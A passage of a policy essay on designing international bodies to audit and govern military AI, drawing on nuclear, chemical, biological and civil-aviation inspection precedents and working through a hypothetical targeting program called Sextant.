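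Cheating would be easier too. The tricks listed in the glossary include falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another site during an inspection. An army could deceive inspectors just by loading an approved version of its software the night before they arrived.

The agency's experience with incomplete declarations is more useful. Its inspectors used to concentrate on the sites states declared, but after the Gulf War they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside them. The agency then began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

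Nuclear safeguards are a weak precedent for inspecting armed forces. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuelling submarine reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors reach conclusions only about selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers. The United States, China and Russia would probably expect similar privileges in any audit of military AI.

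In Iran's case, inspectors could not control what governments did with their findings. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed violations. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*), so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions followed, and then a deal in 2015 that gave inspectors much more access. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Inspectors confirmed that Iran kept complying at first, but it gradually stopped.

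In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board again declared Iran in breach, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had planned the attack well before the vote. Even so, the sequence may make governments wary of admitting inspectors to their military AI programs.

### Chemical weapons and managed access

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare certain chemical plants every year, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit some of them. Guidance from DESNZ, Britain's energy department, describes these visits as a way to build confidence and deter violations.

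A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the location before the inspectors reach the country. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. No inspector may be a national of the accusing or accused state.

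These inspections use managed access, which lets inspectors answer an agreed question while the state keeps unrelated secrets hidden. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings instead of entering them all. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden item is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

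The duty to offer other evidence would work well for military AI. An army that refused to show Sextant's test images could show when and where its engineers had taken them. But the right to log off computers would be a serious problem, because computers would hold most of the evidence in an audit of Sextant and an inspector can learn almost nothing by looking at a server. Computers are mostly irrelevant when inspecting a chemical plant, where an inspector can learn something by looking at a reactor from a doorway.

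Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been reluctant to request challenge inspections, their strongest power. In April 2018 a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. Two years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory". A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may demand one in return.

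Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that it declared, but its forces later used chemical weapons again. Members suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Wasil notes that Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and by that November the organisation had not opened an official investigation.

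### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union ran a large secret program in violation of the treaty until defectors exposed it.

From 1995, negotiators tried to add a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention requiring states to declare relevant laboratories, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's defences against biological attack. Supporters thought visits would at least make cheating riskier.

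Biology is probably the closest of these cases to software. A small team can do forbidden work with ordinary equipment that has many legitimate uses, and can quickly destroy the evidence. The American objection therefore applies strongly to military AI. If an audit is unlikely to catch a determined cheat, states will accept it only if it reveals very little.

### Civil aviation

The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, audits governments and does not directly audit airlines. By January 2025 it had covered 187 states. Auditors work through standard questions on matters such as aviation law, staff qualifications, licensing and accident investigation, and calculate a score:

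score = (satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100

In an aviation audit, a state with satisfactory answers to 300 of 400 applicable questions would score 75%. If auditors cannot get enough evidence that a state complies, they record a deficiency. The IAEA's broadest conclusion, by contrast, rests on finding no sign of undeclared or diverted nuclear material. A body for military AI should copy the aviation rule, because an army that has tested Sextant should easily be able to produce the evidence.

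These audits do find shortcomings. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67% for audits from 2022 to 2024. Of the eight basic elements of oversight that auditors score, the weakest were fixing known safety problems (57.14%) and continued surveillance of licence holders (63.07%). Both depend on what officials do after the government has passed its laws, so the low scores suggest that auditors can find gaps between rules and practice.

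If ICAO's auditors find that a state is letting an operator work below minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international aviation, they tell every member state. ICAO cannot ban an airline, but its members can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 2 if its oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica’s IASA Rating* (2019) reports that Costa Rican airlines could not start new flights to the United States after the country was put in Category 2. Costa Rica was back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

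Governments tolerate audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) largely because they want their airlines to be able to land abroad. Armies have no such reason to admit auditors, and the treaty that created ICAO excludes military aircraft.

| Precedent | What inspectors examine | After a bad finding | What carries over to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Amounts of material, and signs of undeclared work | A report to the Security Council | The search for what a declaration leaves out, but no measurable quantity |
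| Chemical weapons | Declared plants, and suspect sites under managed access | Loss of privileges, or referral to the UN | The duty to offer other evidence when hiding something |
| Biological protocol | Declared laboratories and suspected violations | Never settled in practice, because the talks failed | A warning against audits that expose much and catch little |
| Civil aviation | The state's own oversight | Other states may restrict its airlines | Standard questions, with missing evidence counting against the state |

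### How many systems should inspectors check?

Inspectors cannot examine everything, so they have to take samples. Suppose a state declares 200 military AI systems, of which five break a rule, and inspectors draw 20 at random. The first of the five escapes the sample with a chance of 180 in 200. If it does, the second escapes with a chance of 179 in 199, and so on. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore

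1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196) ≈ 0.41

or about 41%. Larger samples help, but each addition helps less than the one before.

| Systems inspected | Chance of drawing at least one of the five |
|---|---|
| 20 | 41% |
| 40 | 68% |
| 60 | 84% |
| 90 | 95% |
| 200 | 100% |

If the state leaves the five systems unchanged, three yearly audits of 20 systems, with a new sample each time, give about an 80% chance of discovery. That is slightly lower than the chance from inspecting 60 at once, but the state would risk discovery every year.

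Inspectors are more likely to find a violation if they know which kind of system to check. If all five violating systems are among the state's 50 decision-support systems, a random sample of 20 from that group has a 93% chance of including at least one. A state that expected this would move its violations to other kinds of system, so inspectors should keep choosing some systems at random from all those the state has.

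These figures assume inspectors recognise every breach they examine, which is optimistic for software. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20 falls from 41% to 23%. They may also see breaches where there are none. If they wrongly fault one compliant system in 50, a state that obeys every rule has about a one in three chance of at least one false finding in each audit of 20 systems. The body would need a second review before it announced any breach.

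The calculation also covers only declared systems. If the state leaves the five off its list, inspectors could examine all 200 and find nothing. To notice the omission, they would have to compare the list with budgets, contracts, export records or tips from staff. Even an honest state may be unsure what to list, because Sextant might count as one system or as a separate one for each version and each unit that uses it.

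### Chesterman's agency

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, the lawyer Simon Chesterman (2021) draws on the nuclear precedent to propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. States would receive help with peaceful AI in exchange for giving up dangerous uses, much as others received nuclear technology for renouncing the bomb. The main "red line" would prohibit autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI that humans might be unable to contain. States would also have to prevent the use of any system that nobody could trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

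Helsinki and Amsterdam keep public registers of the AI their city governments use. Chesterman considers registers unworkable for tracing systems on a large scale, because states might have to register almost every computer program. Systems could instead carry a digital signature that nobody may remove. Investigators would try to trace rogue systems without one, though Chesterman concedes this might be impossible. A confidential list limited to targeting programs would be far shorter, so the objection to registers is weaker for military audits.

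The agency's board would be a group of member states, modelled on the IAEA's board, which meets five times a year and evaluates compliance. In a serious emergency, the agency would depend on the Security Council, where states with some of the most advanced military AI have vetoes. The agency might also have little to offer in return for restraint, because almost any government can now download a capable AI model, whereas few countries could build a reactor in the 1950s.

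Chesterman argues that a ban on autonomous weapons is attainable if it binds rivals equally, as the bans on chemical and biological weapons do. But each rival would want evidence that the others were complying, and whether a weapon can fire without human control is among the hardest things for an inspector to establish.

### Certifying states instead of systems

Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal partly on aviation. An International AI Organization would certify that a state had adopted agreed minimum rules for civilian AI and was able to enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets.

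Members would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified states, and might refuse to sell those states specialised chips. They could also make these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government would lose its own certificate if it kept trading freely with uncertified states. Members would then not need the political will to punish each violator separately.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, for three reasons. First, private companies were building most of the leading systems. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Second, governments were already discussing domestic rules that an international body could build on. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and Trager and colleagues did not want it to delay civilian regulation. They still favoured work on military rules in parallel,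 and hoped inspectors could later apply methods tested on civilian AI to military systems.

Certifying a state's oversight would suit military AI well, but the trade penalty would not, because an army does not need access to foreign markets to use its own copy of Sextant. The penalty would mostly affect contractors that want to export and states that depend on imported chips or models. The United States and China could largely ignore it, though an ally might refuse to share data with an army that had failed its audit.

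### A minimal military audit

The least intrusive version would cover only how a state reviews and tests its military AI. It could work as follows:

1. **Questions.** States agree on about 30 questions with yes or no answers. For example, can an office outside the program stop a deployment, and do engineers repeat the tests after an update?
2. **Declaration.** The state names the responsible offices and lists its systems under code numbers, with the date of each system's last test. For every test file, it also deposits a hash, the short code that would reveal any later change.
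3. **Inspectors.** The body proposes a team of engineers, lawyers and former officers. The state may reject individuals, but not the whole list.
4. **Sample.** On the first morning, inspectors draw 20 code numbers at random, and the army brings those files the same day.
5. **Reading.** In a closed room, the army covers place names, scores and technical details. Inspectors compare dates, version numbers, signatures, and types of terrain. If a cover hides an answer, the army offers other evidence.
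6. **Interviews.** Inspectors ask testers about the last time they delayed or stopped a deployment, and request the paperwork.
7. **Report.** Missing evidence counts as an unsatisfactory answer. The state has 90 days to reply and propose corrections, and inspectors return later to check them. Members receive the scores, and an immediate warning if an army is using systems that nobody has tested.

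No inspector would touch the software or learn how often Sextant finds a launcher.

### What would the audit detect?

Sextant's army could go wrong in several ways, and inspectors would find only some of them.

| What the army did | Would inspectors find it? |
|---|---|
| Gave no office the power to stop a deployment | Very probably |
| Used Sextant over farmland after testing it only in the desert | Yes, if they drew its file and could see where the army used it |
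| Installed a new recognition model without repeating the tests | Yes, if they drew its file, because the version numbers would differ |
| Found that four in ten recommendations were wrong and used Sextant anyway | No, unless the rules limited errors |
| Let commanders approve forty targets without looking | No, because that would require the logs of its use |
| Left a secret autonomous drone off the list | Very unlikely |

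A sample of 20 from 200 has only a one in ten chance of including Sextant. But if the army is generally careless, inspectors can find evidence of that in other files. Suppose it failed to repeat the tests on 60 of its 200 systems. A sample of 20 would then have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. The audit is therefore much better at finding widespread violations than isolated ones.

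An audit of test files would do almost nothing for a neighbouring state worried about a secret weapon. It would help more with accidents, because untested updates and unfamiliar terrain can cause errors that nobody intends, but it would not cover all of them. For example, India blamed the missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022 on three officers who departed from standard procedures, and inspectors reading test files would probably not have foreseen that.

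An army could also create a testing office for show, with staff who keep perfect files but never stop anything. The interviews are the best defence against this, because testers with real authority should remember cases in which they used it, and inspectors can compare their accounts with the dated files. An army could still coach its staff, but making several people's stories match 20 randomly chosen files takes effort, and a merely careless government is unlikely to bother.

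A good score could also create false confidence, just as a certificate can. Each report should therefore state that inspectors examined procedures and did not test weapons. A high score would give a neighbouring state reason to believe that Sextant's army usually tests its updates, but not that Sextant can distinguish a launcher from an irrigation trailer.

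## Which function fits which stage of agreement and verification?

For most military AI today, a body open to all states could build expertise and spread norms, and a smaller group of willing states could write standards for testing. Either could provide assurance to buyers that ask for it. Audits should wait until states have agreed on a specific rule that can be checked against evidence, and have agreed to let outsiders see that evidence.

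### A grid of the five functions

What a body can do depends on how much states have agreed and how much outsiders can check. The grid below gives the most demanding function that makes sense for each combination of the four levels of agreement and the three levels of verifiability. It is an original synthesis, not an established framework, and a reasonable person could place some entries one row higher or lower.

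| What states have agreed | Outsiders can only compare declarations | Outsiders can read documents and question staff | Outsiders can measure something themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of views | Expertise: training, shared terms | Expertise: practice reviews of volunteers' files | Expertise: joint experiments on public systems |
| 2. Shared principles | Norm diffusion: model policies, questionnaires | Standards for test records and legal reviews | Standards for test methods |
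| 3. Specific rules | Norm diffusion: regular reports, incident warnings | Assurance: reviews of evidence that states volunteer | Assurance: tests and demonstrations |
| 4. Acceptance of checks | Norm diffusion, because auditors would have nothing to examine | Audits of procedures | Audits of equipment and facilities |

Experts can study a subject before any state has promised anything, so expertise fits the earliest stage. A body can spread norms once states share at least a principle, though it can help draft that principle earlier. Drafters of a standard need a principle that shows what states want, and some record or behaviour to specify. Assurance needs a claim precise enough to be shown false, which a specific rule supplies. Audits also need the consent of the state being examined.

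Assurance for buyers is an exception because it needs no agreement between states. A ministry that buys the targeting program Sextant can set the requirement in its own contract.

Diplomats move a commitment down the grid by agreeing on more. It moves to the right when researchers find new ways to check it or negotiators choose a promise that leaves records. States that agreed on more without making compliance easier to check would end up in the bottom left cell, having accepted checks that could not reveal anything. That would be worse than having no inspectors, because people might take a clean report as proof of compliance.

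### Human control over nuclear launch decisions

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a text containing a similar principle at the REAIM summit in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI* (2024). The Seoul text covered many other issues, but China may also have found the principle easier to accept in a direct deal with Washington.

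The two governments have since gone somewhat further. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications, alongside the new channel for AI incidents. After Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider understanding on military AI.

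Bessent's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains two different promises. The first, that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, would cover every drone strike. The second, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", would not cover smaller ones. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

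*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, but have made no formal commitment to renounce the practice. Other nuclear agreements are weak, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 with no successor.

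This case therefore belongs in the second row and first column. The United States and China share a principle, but neither will show its launch procedures to anyone, because an outsider who read them might learn how to disrupt them.

The principle also leaves open what human control means. Suppose that an AI-based warning system produces one false alarm every ten years. If the officers on duty compare each alarm with separate sensors, they reject nine in ten false ones. Over 30 years, the chance that they pass on at least one as real is

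1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If the officers see only what the same AI system shows them, they might reject just half. The chance then rises to

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

A human would still decide whether to launch in both cases, so both arrangements would satisfy the statement from Lima.

Norm diffusion is feasible now, starting with definitions. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015 under China's leadership. They could add an entry on human control that covers detection, assessment and advice as well as the final decision. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside that group and would need another way to agree on definitions.

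To move from norms to standards, states would need evidence about what protects against false alarms. They could run an experiment in which officers from several countries respond to fake alerts with and without AI advice, using an invented warning system so that nobody has to describe a real one. If separate sensors made a large difference, states could require them in a written standard for their own forces.

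Nuclear powers would probably never let an international body inspect their command software. Most of them opposed or declined to support even the 2025 General Assembly resolution that demanded human control, which included no inspections. A strong mandate could also do harm, because governments might stop affirming the principle of human control if doing so gave others a reason to demand access.

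### Tests of targeting programs

The UN's talks on military AI as a whole are still in the top row. But the 45 states that endorsed the REAIM text in A Coruña accept that armies should link each system to the uses they have tested it for. Testing leaves written records, so those states are in the second row and the middle column, where a body could write standards.

The 45 states could begin with software that involves fewer secrets, such as programs that order spare parts. They could try out a common form for test records on these programs, then adapt it for Sextant, since stock-control programs don't have to deal with adversaries disguising objects to fool them. *Benchmark I*, Afina and Mannsperger's report on a 2025 UN conference, describes how the Dutch defence ministry chose logistics as its starting point for AI because it already managed that data well. The Dutch experience also suggests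 that the form should cover data management, which took roughly 80% of the effort of getting an AI system to work. A record that listed only test scores would therefore miss most of what can go wrong.

Meanwhile, all states could benefit from an expert body's help with buying military AI. The United Arab Emirates prefers to develop technology jointly with foreign partners rather than just buy it, and to build in transparency from the start. A joint developer should find it easier to get the records that assurance requires. But most small armies cannot afford joint development, and an army that helped build a program may be reluctant to publicise the program's faults.

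A specific rule would make assurance between states possible. For example, the 45 states could promise to repeat their tests after every change of terrain or recognition model and to keep the results. They would not need to invent the test methods. Perry World House points out that commercial standards and testing practices are partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than anything from a classified program.

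An international certifier with authority to approve or ban targeting programs would face objections from the start, because its staff would have to decide how many mistaken strikes are acceptable. No government has given that decision to an international official, and few voters would want their government to do so.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

States have got furthest here, with an agreed description of the weapons and two more years to develop an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts about half of the UN's members in favour of binding rules. But Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes the November agreement between parties to the weapons convention as minimal. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes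 the lack of a negotiating mandate to American as well as Russian opposition.

The right function depends on which limit states choose, because different limits leave different evidence.

| Possible rule | What outsiders could check | Most a body could do, if states agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop software that can attack without human approval | Declarations | Spread the norm and collect reports |
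| Keep a sealed record of the human approval for each attack | Records and interviews | Review evidence, then audit |
| Keep no more than a set number of armed drones of a declared type | The drones themselves | Audit by counting |

The first rule comes closest to what campaigners want, but sealed records are the most promising option. An expert body could test now whether the records can be forged. If they passed, negotiators could include them in the instrument due by 2028.

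The wording of the body's mandate would also affect which weapons it covers. Dutch warships carry an automatic gun called Goalkeeper that shoots down incoming missiles largely on its own. According to Afina and Mannsperger, it runs on an optimisation algorithm, which the Dutch do not count as AI. Under that definition, a body responsible for "AI weapons" would have no authority over Goalkeeper, while one responsible for all autonomous weapons might have to regulate a defensive gun that sailors depend on. States should decide whether the mandate covers such weapons before they hire inspectors.

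The understanding in Shenzhen does not settle them. Bessent said that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved". A commander who ordered an attack by 500 drones would meet that condition even if the drones then chose their own targets.

An inspectorate for a full ban would have trouble with the major powers under any voting rule. Any of them could veto it in the weapons convention. If the 98 supporters created it themselves, its inspectors would mostly visit countries that don't worry their neighbours. Those inspections might still prove that the methods work, which would help if a major power later changed its mind. But a smaller technical trial could prove the same thing at much lower cost.

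### Should institutions wait for agreement?

The three cases so far assume that a body can start before states agree on rules. The opposite view is that states should agree first and then create whatever institution the rules require.

An early body may fix weak rules in place, which is one reason to wait. If the 45 REAIM states adopted a testing standard next year, the standard would probably demand little more than most of them already do. Contractors would organise their paperwork around it and resist a stricter version. States might also create a body and then ignore it. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban in 1996, although its members still meet every year. Setting up such a forum would also take up time that diplomats could use to persuade governments.

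In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil argues that early limits on a technology appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that expect their lead to be short. The evidence is a dataset of agreements since 1850 that restricted a technology in advance, along with detailed studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. American officials do not talk as if they expect a short lead. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, and called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If Canfil is right, a body designed to restrict military AI in advance would struggle to recruit the United States.

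Canfil's argument applies to restrictions, though, and an expert body does not impose them. The seismologists who prepared for the test ban showed that experts can make a later agreement easier to check. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* goes further and calls for standing international frameworks so that governments can regulate dangerous technologies before they cause harm.

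Some institutions have taken on their functions gradually. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its inspectors most of their work. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, but its provisional organisation in Vienna has built most of a worldwide monitoring network and detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Members already receive the monitoring data, but the organisation cannot use its most intrusive power, on-site inspection, until the treaty takes effect.

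These are famous successes, so they do not show that early institutions usually work. But in both cases the staff had useful work to do before states gave them the power to judge anyone.

Perry World House thinks the common worry that military AI changes too fast for either approach is overstated, because what matters is how quickly armed forces can absorb new technology, which takes years. That is probably true of nuclear command systems and large headquarters, but it is less true of drone units in Ukraine, which often change their equipment within months.

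States could reconcile the two views by writing the order in which functions are added into the founding text. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes a general convention for civilian AI, followed by separate protocols that add obligations as states become willing to accept them. For military AI, the first text could be limited to expertise and norms. States could open a protocol on audits after, say, 30 of them had adopted the same rule on testing and a trial had shown that inspectors could catch deliberate violations. Each standard could expire after five years unless members renewed it, which would make a weak one easier to replace.

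Civil aviation also lets a state depart from an international standard, but the state must tell the UN's aviation agency how its own practice differs. Under a similar rule, an army that did not retest Sextant after small updates would have to say so. Members could then adopt a stricter standard even if some of them could not meet it immediately. Some armies would doubtless file notices too vague to be useful, and the body would have to send these back.

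### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest intergovernmental body on AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), cannot perform any of these functions for armed forces. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. China was the first member to ratify, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by then.

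Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that Article 3 of the agreement expressly limits WAICO to civilian AI. The proposal on Völkerrechtsblog would give such an organisation much stronger powers, but it also leaves military AI to separate treaties.

WAICO may still affect military AI indirectly, because its tasks include coordinating technical standards and helping members build capacity. For example, Sextant's contractor might use a commercial image-recognition model that meets a WAICO standard, and the officials who bought Sextant might have taken a WAICO course in software testing.

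WAICO also shows how fast governments can create an organisation when they want one. It took a year from proposal to signature, probably because one powerful state promoted it and offered to host it, and because members accept few duties. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and with three members, two would be enough for a quorum. Magliveras warns that if few other states ratify it, the organisation could become little more than a bilateral arrangement.

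WAICO's council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting. If only the minimum 20 of its 29 members attended, 14 votes could pass a decision. A major power might risk being outvoted on training courses, but it would be much less likely to take that risk on inspections of its army.

### Universal or limited membership

Magliveras expects some states, including those in the European Union, to stay out of WAICO because they already have their own rules. A military body that only one bloc joined could still train officials and write standards, but it could do little to reassure rivals. Broad membership therefore matters most for functions that depend on trust between rivals.

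In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp described a related dilemma in a paper on whether to centralise AI governance. Strict rules tend to deter states from joining, while rules that every state accepts tend to be weak. A body for military AI can partly avoid this choice by varying its membership by function. The expertise and norms functions demand little of states, so every state should be able to take part. Standards could come from a smaller group that publishes its drafts and admits any state willing to run the tests. Talks about nuclear command need to include only the states that have nuclear weapons, at least at first.

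### One body or several

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes AI governance as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution. World trade, by contrast, has one organisation at its core. The paper cites a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations started 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities started 154.

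Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought a central body could have more political weight, avoid duplicate work and make it easier for small states to take part. It would also give governments fewer chances to pick whichever forum suits them. But central bodies can be slow to create and hard to change, and the three warned that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation.

Military AI gives some support both to concentrating the work in one organisation and to spreading it across several. Small delegations cannot follow every forum, and a Singaporean official told the UN conference in 2025 that inconsistent terms and misunderstandings between delegations were holding back norms. But the REAIM summits continued after the United States suspended its own declaration. If one organisation under American leadership had been doing all the work, all of it might have stopped.

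Another reason to separate assistance from auditing is that a ministry asking for help with Sextant has to admit what it does not understand. It will be less frank if the same staff may return two years later as auditors. Those auditors might also have to judge a test plan that their colleagues wrote.

States would therefore do better with several bodies that share a vocabulary and coordinate their calendars. Existing institutions could do most of the work.

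| Function | Likely host | Members | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence, with experts sent by governments | All states | Pledges for several years |
| Norm diffusion | The UN's structured dialogue, with a small secretariat | All states | The UN budget |
| Standards | A group of willing states, using civilian terms where possible | Any state that helps with trials | Members |
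| Assurance | A pool of engineers and accredited national laboratories | States that ask for help | Members, with modest fees |
| Audits | A new body, once states have a rule to audit | States that accept audits | Fixed shares from members |

The UN's dialogue might not get a secretariat, because the United States and Russia oppose the resolutions behind it. The countries that host the REAIM summits could pay for one instead, though Russia would trust it less than one run by the UN.

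### Money and the role of companies

An audit body would need surprisingly little money if it examined only procedures. Suppose that 60 states joined and each had an audit every three years, which makes 20 audits a year. If eight inspectors spent three weeks on each, including preparation and the report, the total would be

20 × 8 × 3 = 480 weeks of work

That is about 11 full-time inspectors. At $250,000 each they would cost $2.7 million a year. Even if travel, translation and follow-up visits doubled the bill, each member would pay about $90,000 on average. The difficulty is political, because a government that dislikes a finding may withhold its share. Fixing contributions and removing the voting rights of members that do not pay would give some protection.

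The buyer or the member states should pay for assurance, rather than the contractor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A laboratory that depended on Sextant's contractor for income would have a similar incentive to be lenient.

WAICO's founding agreement is more relaxed, allowing money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. That might be acceptable for training courses, but a body that assesses military contractors would find it simpler to refuse their money than to argue over each donation.

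Companies should still have a say, because they know how the systems work. Völkerrechtsblog's proposal includes an advisory council in which developers, affected communities and governments have an equal voice. In a military body, the developers on this council would often advise on rules for their own contracts. As with an expert body, it would be safer to let developers give evidence and leave the decisions to others.

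The quality of that consultation would depend on procedural details. UN bodies already invite companies and researchers to send in their views, but *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) found that it is often unclear how far these submissions shape the final text. Some technical experts never hear about the invitations, and many in poorer countries lack the time or staff to respond. A body could publish a short reply to each proposal, explaining why the proposal was accepted or rejected. If a contractor persuaded the body to drop the farmland test for programs like Sextant, everyone could read why.
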